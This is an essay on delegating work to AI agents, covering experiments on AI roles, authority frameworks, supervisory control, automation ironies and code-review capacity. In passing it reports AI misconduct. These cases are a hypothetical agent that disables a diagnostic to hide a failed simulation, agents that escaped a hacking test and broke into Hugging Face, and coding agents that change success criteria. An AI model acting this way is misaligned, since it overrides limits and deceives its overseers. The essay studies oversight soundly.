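An allocation on paper is of little use if people ignore the AI or overrule it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how people use the same AI model in three different roles. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in 81 groups of three. Players held coloured chips whose value to each player was private. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they had gained. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

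- **Adviser.** The AI recommends a move and gives its reasons, and the player accepts or changes it.
- **Coach.** The player drafts a move, and the AI comments on it before she submits it.
- **Delegate.** The AI makes the move. The player can read its reasons but cannot change or stop it.

The last role gives the player less control than delegation requires, because a person can delegate a bounded task while keeping responsibility for the result and the right to intervene. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and no player could see whether the others were using it. In simulations where the model played all three seats, it achieved 59.5 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 53.7 per cent for groups of people in an earlier study. The players were not told about this advantage.

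| Result | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would prefer this role in future | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Offers made with the AI's help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Change in group gain against the earlier human groups, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, players' own offers | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

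The remaining 21.4 per cent of players would have preferred no AI at all. Fewer than one in five players wanted the role that brought the largest improvement, and the most popular role brought almost none. But the largest improvement is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three roles, which doesn't meet the usual standard of significance. The paper's abstract still describes it as significant. The comparison also relies on 72 human groups from the earlier study rather than a control group from the same one.

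Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter". The delegate's moves took effect unchanged, but players changed 29 per cent of the adviser's recommended offers, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, only 30.5 per cent of players changed their own offer, and when responding to someone else's offer, players kept their first answer 96 per cent of the time.

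But the filter can't explain much of the difference in trade quality between the adviser and delegate games. AI-assisted offers led to almost the same number of accepted trades in both (158 and 160), with similar gains. The larger difference is in the offers players made without help. If those had been only as good in the delegate games as in the adviser games, the average delegate-game trade would have been worth 2.96, hardly more than the 2.94 in the adviser games. Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder swaps, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was to give up control. Zhu and colleagues suspect the second explanation is at least partly right, because players who ignored the adviser gained nothing from the AI-assisted offers around them.

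The experiment gives stronger evidence about behaviour than about gains. Ability was the same in all three games, so assigning roles by ability would have given the same allocation each time. Yet players used the AI to different extents and did different things with its output. Time pressure may explain some of this, since the AI took about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to respond, leaving less time to consider its advice. Players also had no evidence that the AI was better than they were, so it was reasonable for them to want to keep control.

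The game also favours the delegate more than much real work would. Players had no future dealings to protect, whereas in a lasting business relationship a modest, even swap may build trust worth more than the lost gain. The researchers could also calculate the best possible result exactly, which nobody can do for a brief on school phones. There, some of the analyst's changes to the agent's draft may be the most valuable part of her work.

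### Who may decide what

The adviser and the delegate used the same model to choose moves but had different rights to carry them out. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat such rights as a separate part of the design. Three of the nine considerations in their 9A framework concern how to organise the work. *Activity* is what needs doing, *actor* is who does it, and *authority* is who may turn a contribution into a decision that matters.

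Authority applies to particular actions. One participant may be allowed to propose an experiment, another to approve it and a third to stop it. A job title such as "critic" doesn't settle this, because a critic agent may find a serious flaw and have no right to halt the work. Zheng and colleagues compare three AI research systems, based on their published descriptions:

| System | What AI does | What a person decides |
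|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | A lead agent directs discussions among scientist agents and coordinates their work | The research objective, and whether to redirect the inquiry |
| AutoResearchClaw | Agents carry the research from one stage to the next | Whether work continues past set checkpoints |
| Co-Scientist | Specialised agents generate and rank hypotheses | Which hypotheses go on to experiments |

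In each system, AI does much of the work and a person keeps an important decision, but that decision comes at a different point. A scientist using the Virtual Lab can change the direction of the inquiry. With Co-Scientist, she chooses from hypotheses the agents have already ranked, so they may strongly influence her choice even though they have no right to make it. The education analyst is in a similar position if her agent screens the studies, because she signs the brief but the agent has determined most of what she has read.

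For this reason, Zheng and colleagues consider human approval meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. The analyst would need at least a list of excluded studies, with reasons, and enough time before the deadline to act on it.

Roles can also change during a project. Lou and colleagues want teams to specify roles clearly but stay flexible enough to exchange them when conditions change. Zheng and colleagues suggest that researchers review an agent's work closely at first and delegate more once repeated evaluation shows that it is reliable. Repeated failures would justify moving work or decisions back to people. Someone needs the authority to make these changes, and the team should record them so that later work follows the new roles.

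The other six considerations concern coordination and evaluation. For example, Zheng and colleagues would test whether a critic agent improves research by comparing the system with and without the critic, using the same model and a similar total computing budget. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra computation rather than the critic's role. They have not yet tested the framework in real scientific work, and they acknowledge that its reviews and records take time and money. For small, low-risk tasks whose results are easy to check, they think simple assistance or a mostly autonomous agent may be better.

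## Delegation, outsourcing and co-development told apart

Two analysts could give an AI agent the same authority over the same literature review, yet one could defend the finished brief when a minister asks about it while the other could only repeat what it says. A description of who does what would miss this difference, because the roles and rights are the same in both cases. The usual terms for handing work to AI don't help much either, because writers use them inconsistently.

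*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "delegation" for almost any case of a person giving tasks or responsibilities to an AI system. Its model is a chief executive, Alice, who hands responsibilities to an employee, Bob. *The social consequences of AI delegation* uses the word for people who let a language model stand in for their own deliberation about matters such as health, law or money, and acknowledges that the evidence for this is uneven. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, reserve it for handing over authority and responsibility along with a task. For them, "outsourcing" can mean something as minor as passing a routine step to a subroutine. *DoubleAgents* (2025) presents a system for coordination jobs such as organising seminars. Its aim is to let people "offload as much as possible to AI while maintaining control",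 which could describe either of the two analysts.

"Co-development" has no settled use. The closest term is "co-improvement", Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster's name for AI research that people and AI do together so that both become more capable.

### Three terms and five questions

From here on, delegation means giving another party a bounded task and the authority to carry it out, while keeping responsibility for the result. Outsourcing is delegation in which the person no longer has the knowledge needed to judge or redo the work. In co-development, the person and the AI both shape the goal and the product as it develops, and the person's understanding grows with it.

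Outsourcing is therefore a kind of delegation. Below, "delegation" on its own refers only to cases where the person has kept her knowledge, and the table compares these cases with outsourcing.

| Question | Delegation | Outsourcing | Co-development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The person | The person, perhaps only in outline | Person and AI both shape it |
| Can the goal change during the work? | Only if the person gives a new instruction | Yes, and the person may not notice | Yes, in response to each draft |
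| Who can judge the result? | The person | An outside expert, if anyone | The person |
| Who could redo it? | The person, more slowly | The AI or an outside expert | The person, at least the main steps |
| Who learns from it? | The person, a little, by checking | Hardly anyone | The person, throughout |

An AI system can shape a person's goal without wanting anything itself. Suppose the education analyst asks for evidence on banning phones in schools, and the agent's first draft shows that nearly all the studies concern pupils over eleven, so she decides to write only about secondary schools. The draft has changed what she is trying to find out, although she made the decision herself.

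The third and fourth questions often have different answers. In *HAIF*, a framework for managing teams that use AI, Bara (2026) points out that a developer who cannot write the best possible sorting algorithm can still verify that one works. She depends on someone else to produce the work but can refuse it when it is bad, so her position is closer to delegation than to outsourcing. Her ability to judge may depend on her tools. A research agenda from AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. If they can run it against good tests, they can at least judge that, as pilots can judge their speed with speed bugs.

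"No longer" in the definition of outsourcing fits someone who has lost a skill, but someone who never had it is in the same position when the result arrives. The fifth question mainly concerns people, because current AI systems retain little from one job to the next. Tomašev and colleagues describe long-term memory as an open research problem.

### What makes delegation between people work

By these definitions, people outsource all the time, mostly without harm. A patient can neither judge nor redo her surgeon's work, but other people can judge it. According to DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, her confidence rests partly on the profession and the hospital, both backed by law.

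AI agents lack much of this support. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from AISI, that the agents "remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" that make delegation to people tolerably safe. Delegating to people still carries some risk. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats misalignment as something to expect wherever one party delegates to another, since people bring their own, sometimes competing, values to a task. Economists call a version of this the principal-agent problem. For example, an employee with other motives may withhold information or quietly do something different from what the employer wanted.

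People manage the problem with several kinds of support, and AI agents lack some more completely than others.

One is shared context. No instruction covers everything, and a colleague fills the gaps with what she knows about the office and the purpose of the work. Slides for a tutorial at NeurIPS (2024), a machine-learning conference, describe similar gaps in contracts, which courts and custom fill with what the parties could "reasonably" have had in mind. Current AI agents do sometimes stop and ask what the user meant, so Bara's claim that an agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter seems too strong. A user can also give an agent a great deal of background, but she has to think of giving it, whereas the analyst's colleague already knows that the minister promised teachers a decision by spring.

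Professional norms are harder to classify. In the abstract for her ICML talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argues that societies align people by teaching them which behaviour is acceptable, not by giving them the same preferences. Formal and informal institutions settle what counts as acceptable. Training gives AI models something similar, and DeBardeleben compares it, in a limited sense, to a moral upbringing, but models don't belong to a profession that could expel them.

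This leads to his main argument, which he calls accountability asymmetry. A person acts knowing that she may face the consequences, but an AI agent has no career or licence to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. His example is an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a numerical tolerance, or switch off the diagnostic that shows energy going missing, and the run would finish with the scientific problem hidden. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows she could be held responsible for the shortcut. Engineers can retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but that possibility gave it no personal stake when it chose.

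In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue". The system was still pursuing its assigned objective after OpenAI had reduced its refusals and the containment had failed. The threat of prison would have given a human security tester another reason to stop.

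Liability is the support that survives best, because courts can still hold whoever deployed the agent responsible. Perhaps that is enough, since aviation manages by holding companies and people accountable, not the autopilot. DeBardeleben accepts much of this objection, but replies that liability affects the organisation, and mostly after the damage, so the organisation has to turn it into limits and reviews that work before an agent acts. He is also wary of giving AI systems a stake of their own, since a system with something to lose might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

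With so much of the support missing, more depends on whether the person can judge the work herself. Voudouris and colleagues name five weak points in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, and people disagree about values. They can attend to only so much work at once, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they may not know enough to verify what an expert system produces. This lack of expertise turns delegation into outsourcing. Limited attention can have much the same effect when an expert knows enough to judge the work but doesn't have time to do it.

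### Fitting the agent's freedom to the task

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven properties of a task that should influence how someone delegates it. Besides obvious ones such as cost and duration, four say most about how much freedom to give an agent:

| Property | Easier to hand over | Harder to hand over | What the harder task calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Code with good tests | Open-ended research | A more trusted delegate or expensive checking |
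| Reversibility | Drafting an email | Sending it, or deleting a database | Confirmation before the agent acts |
| Context | A task that needs no background | A task that needs long history or private records | Narrow, temporary access |
| Subjectivity | A factual question | A compelling logo | Repeated feedback from a person |

These properties first affect how much autonomy an agent has. It may have a narrow task with strict specifications, or authority to break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. Where mistakes are serious, it would get access only for the task at hand, and sometimes only after a person approves. Reversibility also determines how to handle failure. If the agent writes a bad draft, the system can reassign the work to another agent, but if it fails halfway through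 an important and irreversible action, it should stop immediately or call a person.

Monitoring varies in a similar way. Checking only the final result takes little effort and suits the extraction of figures from papers, where the analyst can compare a table with its sources. It would work badly for the literature search, because the analyst can't tell from a list of good studies whether the agent missed others. For long or critical tasks, or where the method matters as much as the result, Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process itself. All this takes effort, so they also expect that some tasks will be too short and safe to justify it.

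Their most distinctive rule is to delegate only what someone or something can verify. If a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until there is a way to check each piece. This should prevent a good deal of outsourcing, but it can't prevent all of it, because somebody also has to judge the whole. Every figure in the phone brief could match its source and every study could meet the criteria, and the recommendation might still be wrong because the studies came from schools unlike the ones the minister is responsible for.

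The rule is also hard to apply to subjective tasks. A client who asks for a compelling logo often discovers what she wants by rejecting the first few drafts. As her goal changes, the work starts to look like co-development. Tomašev and colleagues allow for feedback loops and midway changes to the specification, but their framework centres on tasks that one party defines and another completes. They support this proposed framework with earlier research on organisations and AI rather than with their own experiments.

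### Work without a handover

Bara's framework, also published in February 2026, is for everyday use in software teams. A team rates each task by how well defined it is, how easy the result is to verify, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task before. The ratings place the task in one of four tiers. At the lowest, a person does the work with some help from the AI, and at the highest, the AI works alone within set limits while people audit it occasionally. A task that is hard to verify stays at the lowest tier, and if an error would also be serious, the team doesn't use AI at all.

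A task can move up a tier only after several work cycles with few errors, but any team member can move it down at once. Bara recommends at least three, five and eight cycles for the successive promotions, which adds up to at least 32 weeks with two-week cycles. If each new model has to start again from the bottom, a team that changes models twice a year would never reach the highest tier. It is hard to say whether this is sensible caution or a flaw in the thresholds, because nobody has tested them. Bara calls them reasoned estimates and leaves all field testing to future work, and the example of a team using the framework is invented.

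Bara admits that HAIF does not solve the problem of how to validate work that a person and an AI develop together. The framework assumes that a person specifies a task, hands it over, receives an output and validates it. When a consultant develops a strategy with an AI assistant over 40 turns of dialogue, there is no single AI output to validate. HAIF puts this in its lowest tier, as human work with assistance, which Bara considers technically correct but too vague about what validation would mean. He distinguishes cases in which the person keeps clear control of the direction from those in which the AI substantially influences it, and says that a proper model of such work does not yet exist.

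In the meantime he suggests that the person pause every 25 to 30 minutes, or whenever the direction changes, and state in her own words what she has decided and why. She should also note each change of direction that came from the AI and review those changes at the end. Before finishing, she should be able to give, without help, the three strongest arguments against her conclusion. These exercises test the person's understanding, while the rest of HAIF mostly checks the product. Co-development needs both, because by definition her understanding must grow along with the work.

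### Four hard cases

Suppose the analyst works out her recommendation over forty messages and accepts every suggestion the assistant makes. This looks like co-development, because the goal has moved and both sides have contributed. But if she can't explain the recommendation without reopening the chat, she has gradually outsourced it. Accepting every suggestion doesn't prove this, because the suggestions may all have been good and she may have thought hard about each. What matters is whether she would have caught a bad one. Bara suggests that experienced teams plant known errors in AI output and count how many their reviewers find, which would work here too.

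Her approvals are open to doubt, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these make them less sceptical and encourage them to rely too much on the AI. So her satisfaction with the conversation is poor evidence that she understood it. Her signature can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is there mainly to absorb the blame. They propose making approval take some effort when a decision is uncertain or critical, and leaving routine steps alone, because people who face constant requests stop reading them.

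The opposite case is an expert who sends one precise instruction. A statistician tells an agent to rerun an analysis without the schools that already had a ban when the study began, and a minute later she has the new table. This is delegation, even though there was no conversation and she learned nothing about method. She chose the goal, she can inspect the code and recognise an implausible figure, and she could have done the work herself. The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is delegating or outsourcing.

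Her position could change if she never did such work herself again. In Bara's invented example, a developer remarks, "I haven't written a unit test from scratch in three months," and the team schedules a round of tests that people write without AI. The developer may not have lost the skill after three months without practice, and trying to write a test would show whether they have.

A third case is the junior analyst who learns by reviewing. She has the agent extract results from sixty papers, checks each figure against the original, and knows the studies well by the end. This still isn't co-development, because the goal stayed fixed and the agent had no part in shaping it. But it may have started as something close to outsourcing. When a paper reports four different effects, a beginner can confirm that the agent copied one correctly without knowing whether it was the right one to copy. As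 she learns to judge which effect is the right one, the same task becomes delegation.

Until then, someone senior has to check the choices she can't yet judge. Bara observes that validating AI work takes the skills of the same experts whose time the AI was supposed to save. He counts validation as weekly practice for those skills but also requires periods of work without AI, so he does not rely on validation alone to maintain them.

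In the last case, a team of five uses a forecasting model that the agent built, and only one member understands it. The team is delegating, but each of the other four is outsourcing, to their colleague as much as to the AI. Both descriptions are correct because the team as a whole can judge the model, while those four individually cannot. The team is the right unit to consider when assessing whether its forecasts are safe to use, provided that the expert reviews them and the others listen to her.

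If the expert resigns, the team is outsourcing from then on, even though the AI and the task are the same. Naming another owner for the forecasts would not help. Bara wants every AI output to have a named human owner, but he says an owner needs the time, skill and authority to reject the work, and he calls ownership performative when the owner never reviews anything. Even if the expert stays, she may have more to check than she can manage. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control, the number of people one manager can effectively supervise, and ask how many agents one expert can oversee before fatigue and errors set in. The arrangement would be less fragile if a second team member followed some of her reviews.

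### Moving between them in one project

Some cases are hard because the answers to the five questions come in degrees and sometimes conflict. The analyst might be able to judge how a study chose its schools but not how it handled missing data. When the answers conflict, the third question should usually count most, because a person who can judge the work can still reject it, whatever else she has given up.

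One project can also include all three. In her two weeks on the phone brief, the analyst might co-develop the question with the agent on the first day, revising it as early findings come in. She then delegates the search and the extraction. If the agent combines the results with a statistical method she has never learned, she has outsourced that step, unless a statistician at the ministry checks it for her. Afterwards she and the agent may go back to working together, this time on the recommendation. Field researchers have used names such as "centaurs", "cyborgs" and "self-automators" for people who work with AI in different ways, but one person can also change how they work with it within a few days.

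Bara's hypothetical team also mixes its arrangements. Over two weeks, AI writes unit tests that people check by sampling and drafts documentation that they review in full. It only assists with a script that moves customer data, and the team bars it from the security review. The tiers record how independently the AI works, not how much the people still know. Two teams could sample the same share of AI-written tests even though one no longer has anyone who can write a test or recognise a bad one.

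The change from delegation to outsourcing is easy to miss because nobody has to decide on it. The instructions stay the same and the output looks as good as before. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so that they can still accurately judge the work they delegate. For the phone brief, the analyst could extract the results from three papers herself before she opens the agent's table.

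## What supervising an AI agent requires

A person who can judge an agent's work still needs time to review it, has to notice when something is going wrong and must have a way to stop it. Engineers studied this job, which they call supervisory control, for decades before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Pilots do this with an autopilot, and factory operators do it with robots.

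### Sheridan's five stages

Thomas Sheridan, one of the three researchers behind the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervisor's job into five stages. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, used his framework as the starting point for a study of programmers who work with AI agents. With an airline pilot as the supervisor, the stages are roughly these:

1. Plan: she works out what the autopilot can do and settles the goal, the limits and the overall approach, such as a route and a cruising altitude.
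2. Teach: she turns the plan into commands that the autopilot can carry out.
3. Monitor: she watches the instruments to see whether the flight is going as intended.
4. Intervene: she changes the commands or takes more direct control, perhaps because a storm lies ahead.
5. Learn: after the flight she thinks over what happened and uses it to plan the next one.

The stages form two loops. In the inner loop, the pilot intervenes by entering a new command, then returns to monitoring. She may repeat this many times in one flight. In the outer loop, she learns from her interventions and uses the lessons in her next plan. If she has to make the same correction on every flight, she should probably change her plans. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts six stages because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening. That distinction is useful with AI agents, since a user can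 often see that a program fails long before she knows why.

### From five stages to seven

Park and colleagues observed 19 developers who had at least three years' experience and regularly used coding agents. Each brought a task from a real project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's framework and asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They built a first version of a new framework from eight sessions, compared it with each of the other eleven, and revised it where it didn't fit.

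| Sheridan's stage | Stages with a coding agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The plan is also the agent's first instruction |
| Teach | Teach | Only corrections remain in this stage |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers don't always watch, and they judge the finished work separately |
| Intervene | Teach, Manual Fix | The developer prompts the agent again or corrects the work herself |
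| Learn | Update Assets | Lessons go into files that guide the agent next time |

Teaching moved to after the agent had started work, because an agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, whereas an older automated system needs the plan translated into its own commands. The developers often went over a plan several times, sometimes with criticism from the agent, before letting it start. After that, they taught it only when something had gone wrong, for example by adding a detail they had left out.

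Monitoring split into waiting and inspection because an agent can run for long periods without help. Park and colleagues call the first stage Wait. Some developers used the time to start another agent on a different task, and one watched YouTube. Afterwards, the developers inspected the result by reading the changed code, running tests and trying out the new feature. One of them said that a plan never captures everything, so the agent fills the gaps with guesses that become visible only at review. Waiting is therefore risky, because an agent that guesses wrongly in its first minute can build on that guess for an hour before anyone checks.

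After a review, the developer can prompt the agent again, then monitor and review its new work. If it is quicker, she can make the correction herself and then review her own fix. If she notices a fundamental problem while the agent is still running, she stops it and returns to the plan.

In Sheridan's Learn stage, the supervisor updates her own understanding. In Update Assets, the optional stage that replaces Learn, a developer writes what she has learned into instruction files or project documents. This change matters because the files can improve while her understanding stays the same. If her understanding falls far enough behind the code, her delegation has become outsourcing.

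The study involved 19 people in 40-minute sessions, so it can't represent how developers in general supervise work that lasts for weeks. All the participants also saw Sheridan's stages before drawing a diagram, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced how participants divided up their work. The seven stages plausibly describe what some experienced users do, but the study did not test whether those users supervise well.

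### Three demands and three strategies

Park and colleagues then used the framework to analyse Reddit discussions, starting with 41,757 posts written in three developer forums between May and August 2026. A language model filtered the posts and marked passages about any of the seven stages. The researchers kept the 102 threads with the most such passages, which contained 12,912 comments.

The researchers found three demands that run through several stages. Developers have to keep the agent's work in line with what they intended, because agents changed the success criteria, added unrequested features or got stuck. Repeated corrections could make this worse, because the agent sometimes began to build on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also have to enforce quality standards, because code that works may still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Finally, they have to keep understanding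 a program they are no longer writing, so some read along while the agent works, and some still write the most difficult parts by hand.

One strategy is to put more effort into the plan. A developer might list the files an agent may change and the behaviour it must preserve, or define in one line when the task is finished. Some developers have two models criticise each other's plans until they agree.

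Developers can also share the supervision with other agents. One agent writes the code and a second reviews it, perhaps with separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity, so that the developer sees only work that has passed those checks. One developer built a relay between two agents; it freezes and alerts the developer if anything odd happens. Other developers make small edits themselves because explaining them to an agent would take longer.

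Developers also turn corrections they keep repeating into something permanent, such as a file of the agent's past mistakes or a program that runs the relevant test after every edit. The program runs every time, whereas an agent may stop following written guidance once its context fills up.

These strategies don't meet the three demands equally well. A good plan can help with all three demands, and one developer reported that planning gave them a much better understanding of the design before any code existed. Review by other agents is more likely to improve quality than understanding, because a developer who receives cleaner work has less reason to read it closely.

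The posters are not typical developers. Of the 102 threads, 96 come from forums for users of two particular agents, Claude Code and Codex, and the selection favoured people who write a lot about supervision. Some said that with a good enough plan their agents ran for days and produced clean code, but nobody checked the code. The researchers counted 1,114 relevant passages in the first 30 threads, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 monitoring. This suggests that review occupies these developers most, although the figures measure what people discuss, not how they spend their time.

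### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that supervising a machine that does most of the work can be harder than doing the work. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to automate them out of the system, but have to leave them every task that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often the hardest ones, and lose the practice that the easier work gave them.

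The two problems combine when the automation fails. Because something is wrong with the plant, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But after months of watching, an experienced operator may have lost her manual skill. She overcorrects, and when a reading swings about, she can't easily tell whether the original fault or her own adjustment caused it. Her knowledge of the process also fades. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would have no such experience. Researchers have since begun to measure similar losses among people who use AI.

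Monitoring is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

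Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a human operator to make sure those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". The operator can at best judge in a general way whether the decisions look acceptable.

Not all of this carries over to AI agents. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a programmer can usually leave a suspicious change until the next day, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Checking a result, such as the output of a sorting algorithm, can also be much easier than producing it, so supervising an agent isn't always impossible.

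Other parts of Bainbridge's analysis apply well to AI agents. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer who returns to three agents after an hour needs the same kind of preparation for each one, but may not take the time. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. A coding agent that patches one failing test after another could similarly hide a bad design from its reviewer.

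She proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. If people have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they would get the least practice. One of the Reddit posters came up with a similar remedy, periodically rewriting a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

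Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It has held up well enough that Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for places where the ironies persist in three fields that depend heavily on technology. In one study she cited, which is especially relevant to reviewing an agent's work, operators with a computer aid did worse than those without, because they made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

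### Review as a capacity

Checking takes time, so a team can review only a limited number of changes. Suppose a developer can spend four hours a day on review and needs 30 minutes to examine a change properly. She can review 8 changes a day. If her agents produce 20 a day and she spends 30 minutes on each one she reviews, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After five days it would reach 60 changes, which would take her seven and a half days to review. To look at all 20 each day, she would have to spend only 12 minutes on each.

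If a reviewer receives *n* changes a day, needs *m* minutes for each and has *H* minutes a day for review, her backlog grows by *n* − *H*/*m* changes a day. To avoid a backlog, she has to cut the time for each change to *H*/*n*, so doubling the number of changes halves the time she can spend on each.

The calculation leaves out the need to review changes again after they are corrected. If one change in four needs a second review of the same length, 20 changes require 25 reviews, and she has 9.6 minutes for each.

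She could spend more time on the risky changes. If four of the twenty are risky and get the full 30 minutes each, the other sixteen get seven and a half minutes each. This makes sense if she can tell which changes are risky before reviewing them. An AI reviewer might also save her some work, but if it cuts her time per change from 30 minutes to 20, she can still cover only 12 changes. The most reliable remedy is to have the agents produce fewer changes, though this conflicts with the aim of a manager who bought them to increase output.

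### What one company did when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were each opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, an increase of 2.09 times. AI use accounts for only part of that increase. After allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month, the paper estimates that AI use multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46. Even that estimate is uncertain, according to the paper, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

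The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
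| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what the calculation predicts if reviewers have no more time than before. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. If that share and the total volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold.

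The company seems to have first built up a backlog and then reviewed less. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion. Among those that received a written comment from a person, one in ten took more than about 114 hours at the peak. Overall waiting times fell in early 2026, but pull requests with written comments still took longer than before the increase. He and colleagues therefore conclude that the company caught up by letting more work bypass its reviewers.

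The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes probably reflect a busier developer rather than worse code.

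These results strongly support the worry that human review can't keep up with AI, but they don't show that the software got worse. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and neither measure captures code that is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Silent approval doesn't necessarily mean careless review, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and half of all pull requests were already approved silently before the rush. The AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. The company adopted AI tools eagerly and set no limits on spending for them, so other firms may see different effects on both output and review.

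He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People there reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, which may mean that reviewers were paying less attention or that the changes were getting longer. If reviewers are paying less attention to all changes, labelling the AI-written ones won't do much to fix that.

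Evidence on how much scrutiny AI-assisted code gets in open-source projects is mixed. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those written by people, although agents' work was merged faster on average. Reviewers may trust a colleague's name more than an agent's, but the two studies can't show whether this is true because they cover different kinds of contribution.

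### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the developer with 12 minutes for each change approves one that brings down her company's payment system. Anyone who looks up the change will see her name beside the approval, but not the nineteen other changes she had to review that day. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term that Tomašev and colleagues use for a person who takes the blame without real control. Elish studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. Her cases include the operators at Three Mile Island and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

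The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. A company may create one without meaning to, by adding a human approval step to improve its decisions and ending up with a convenient person to blame.

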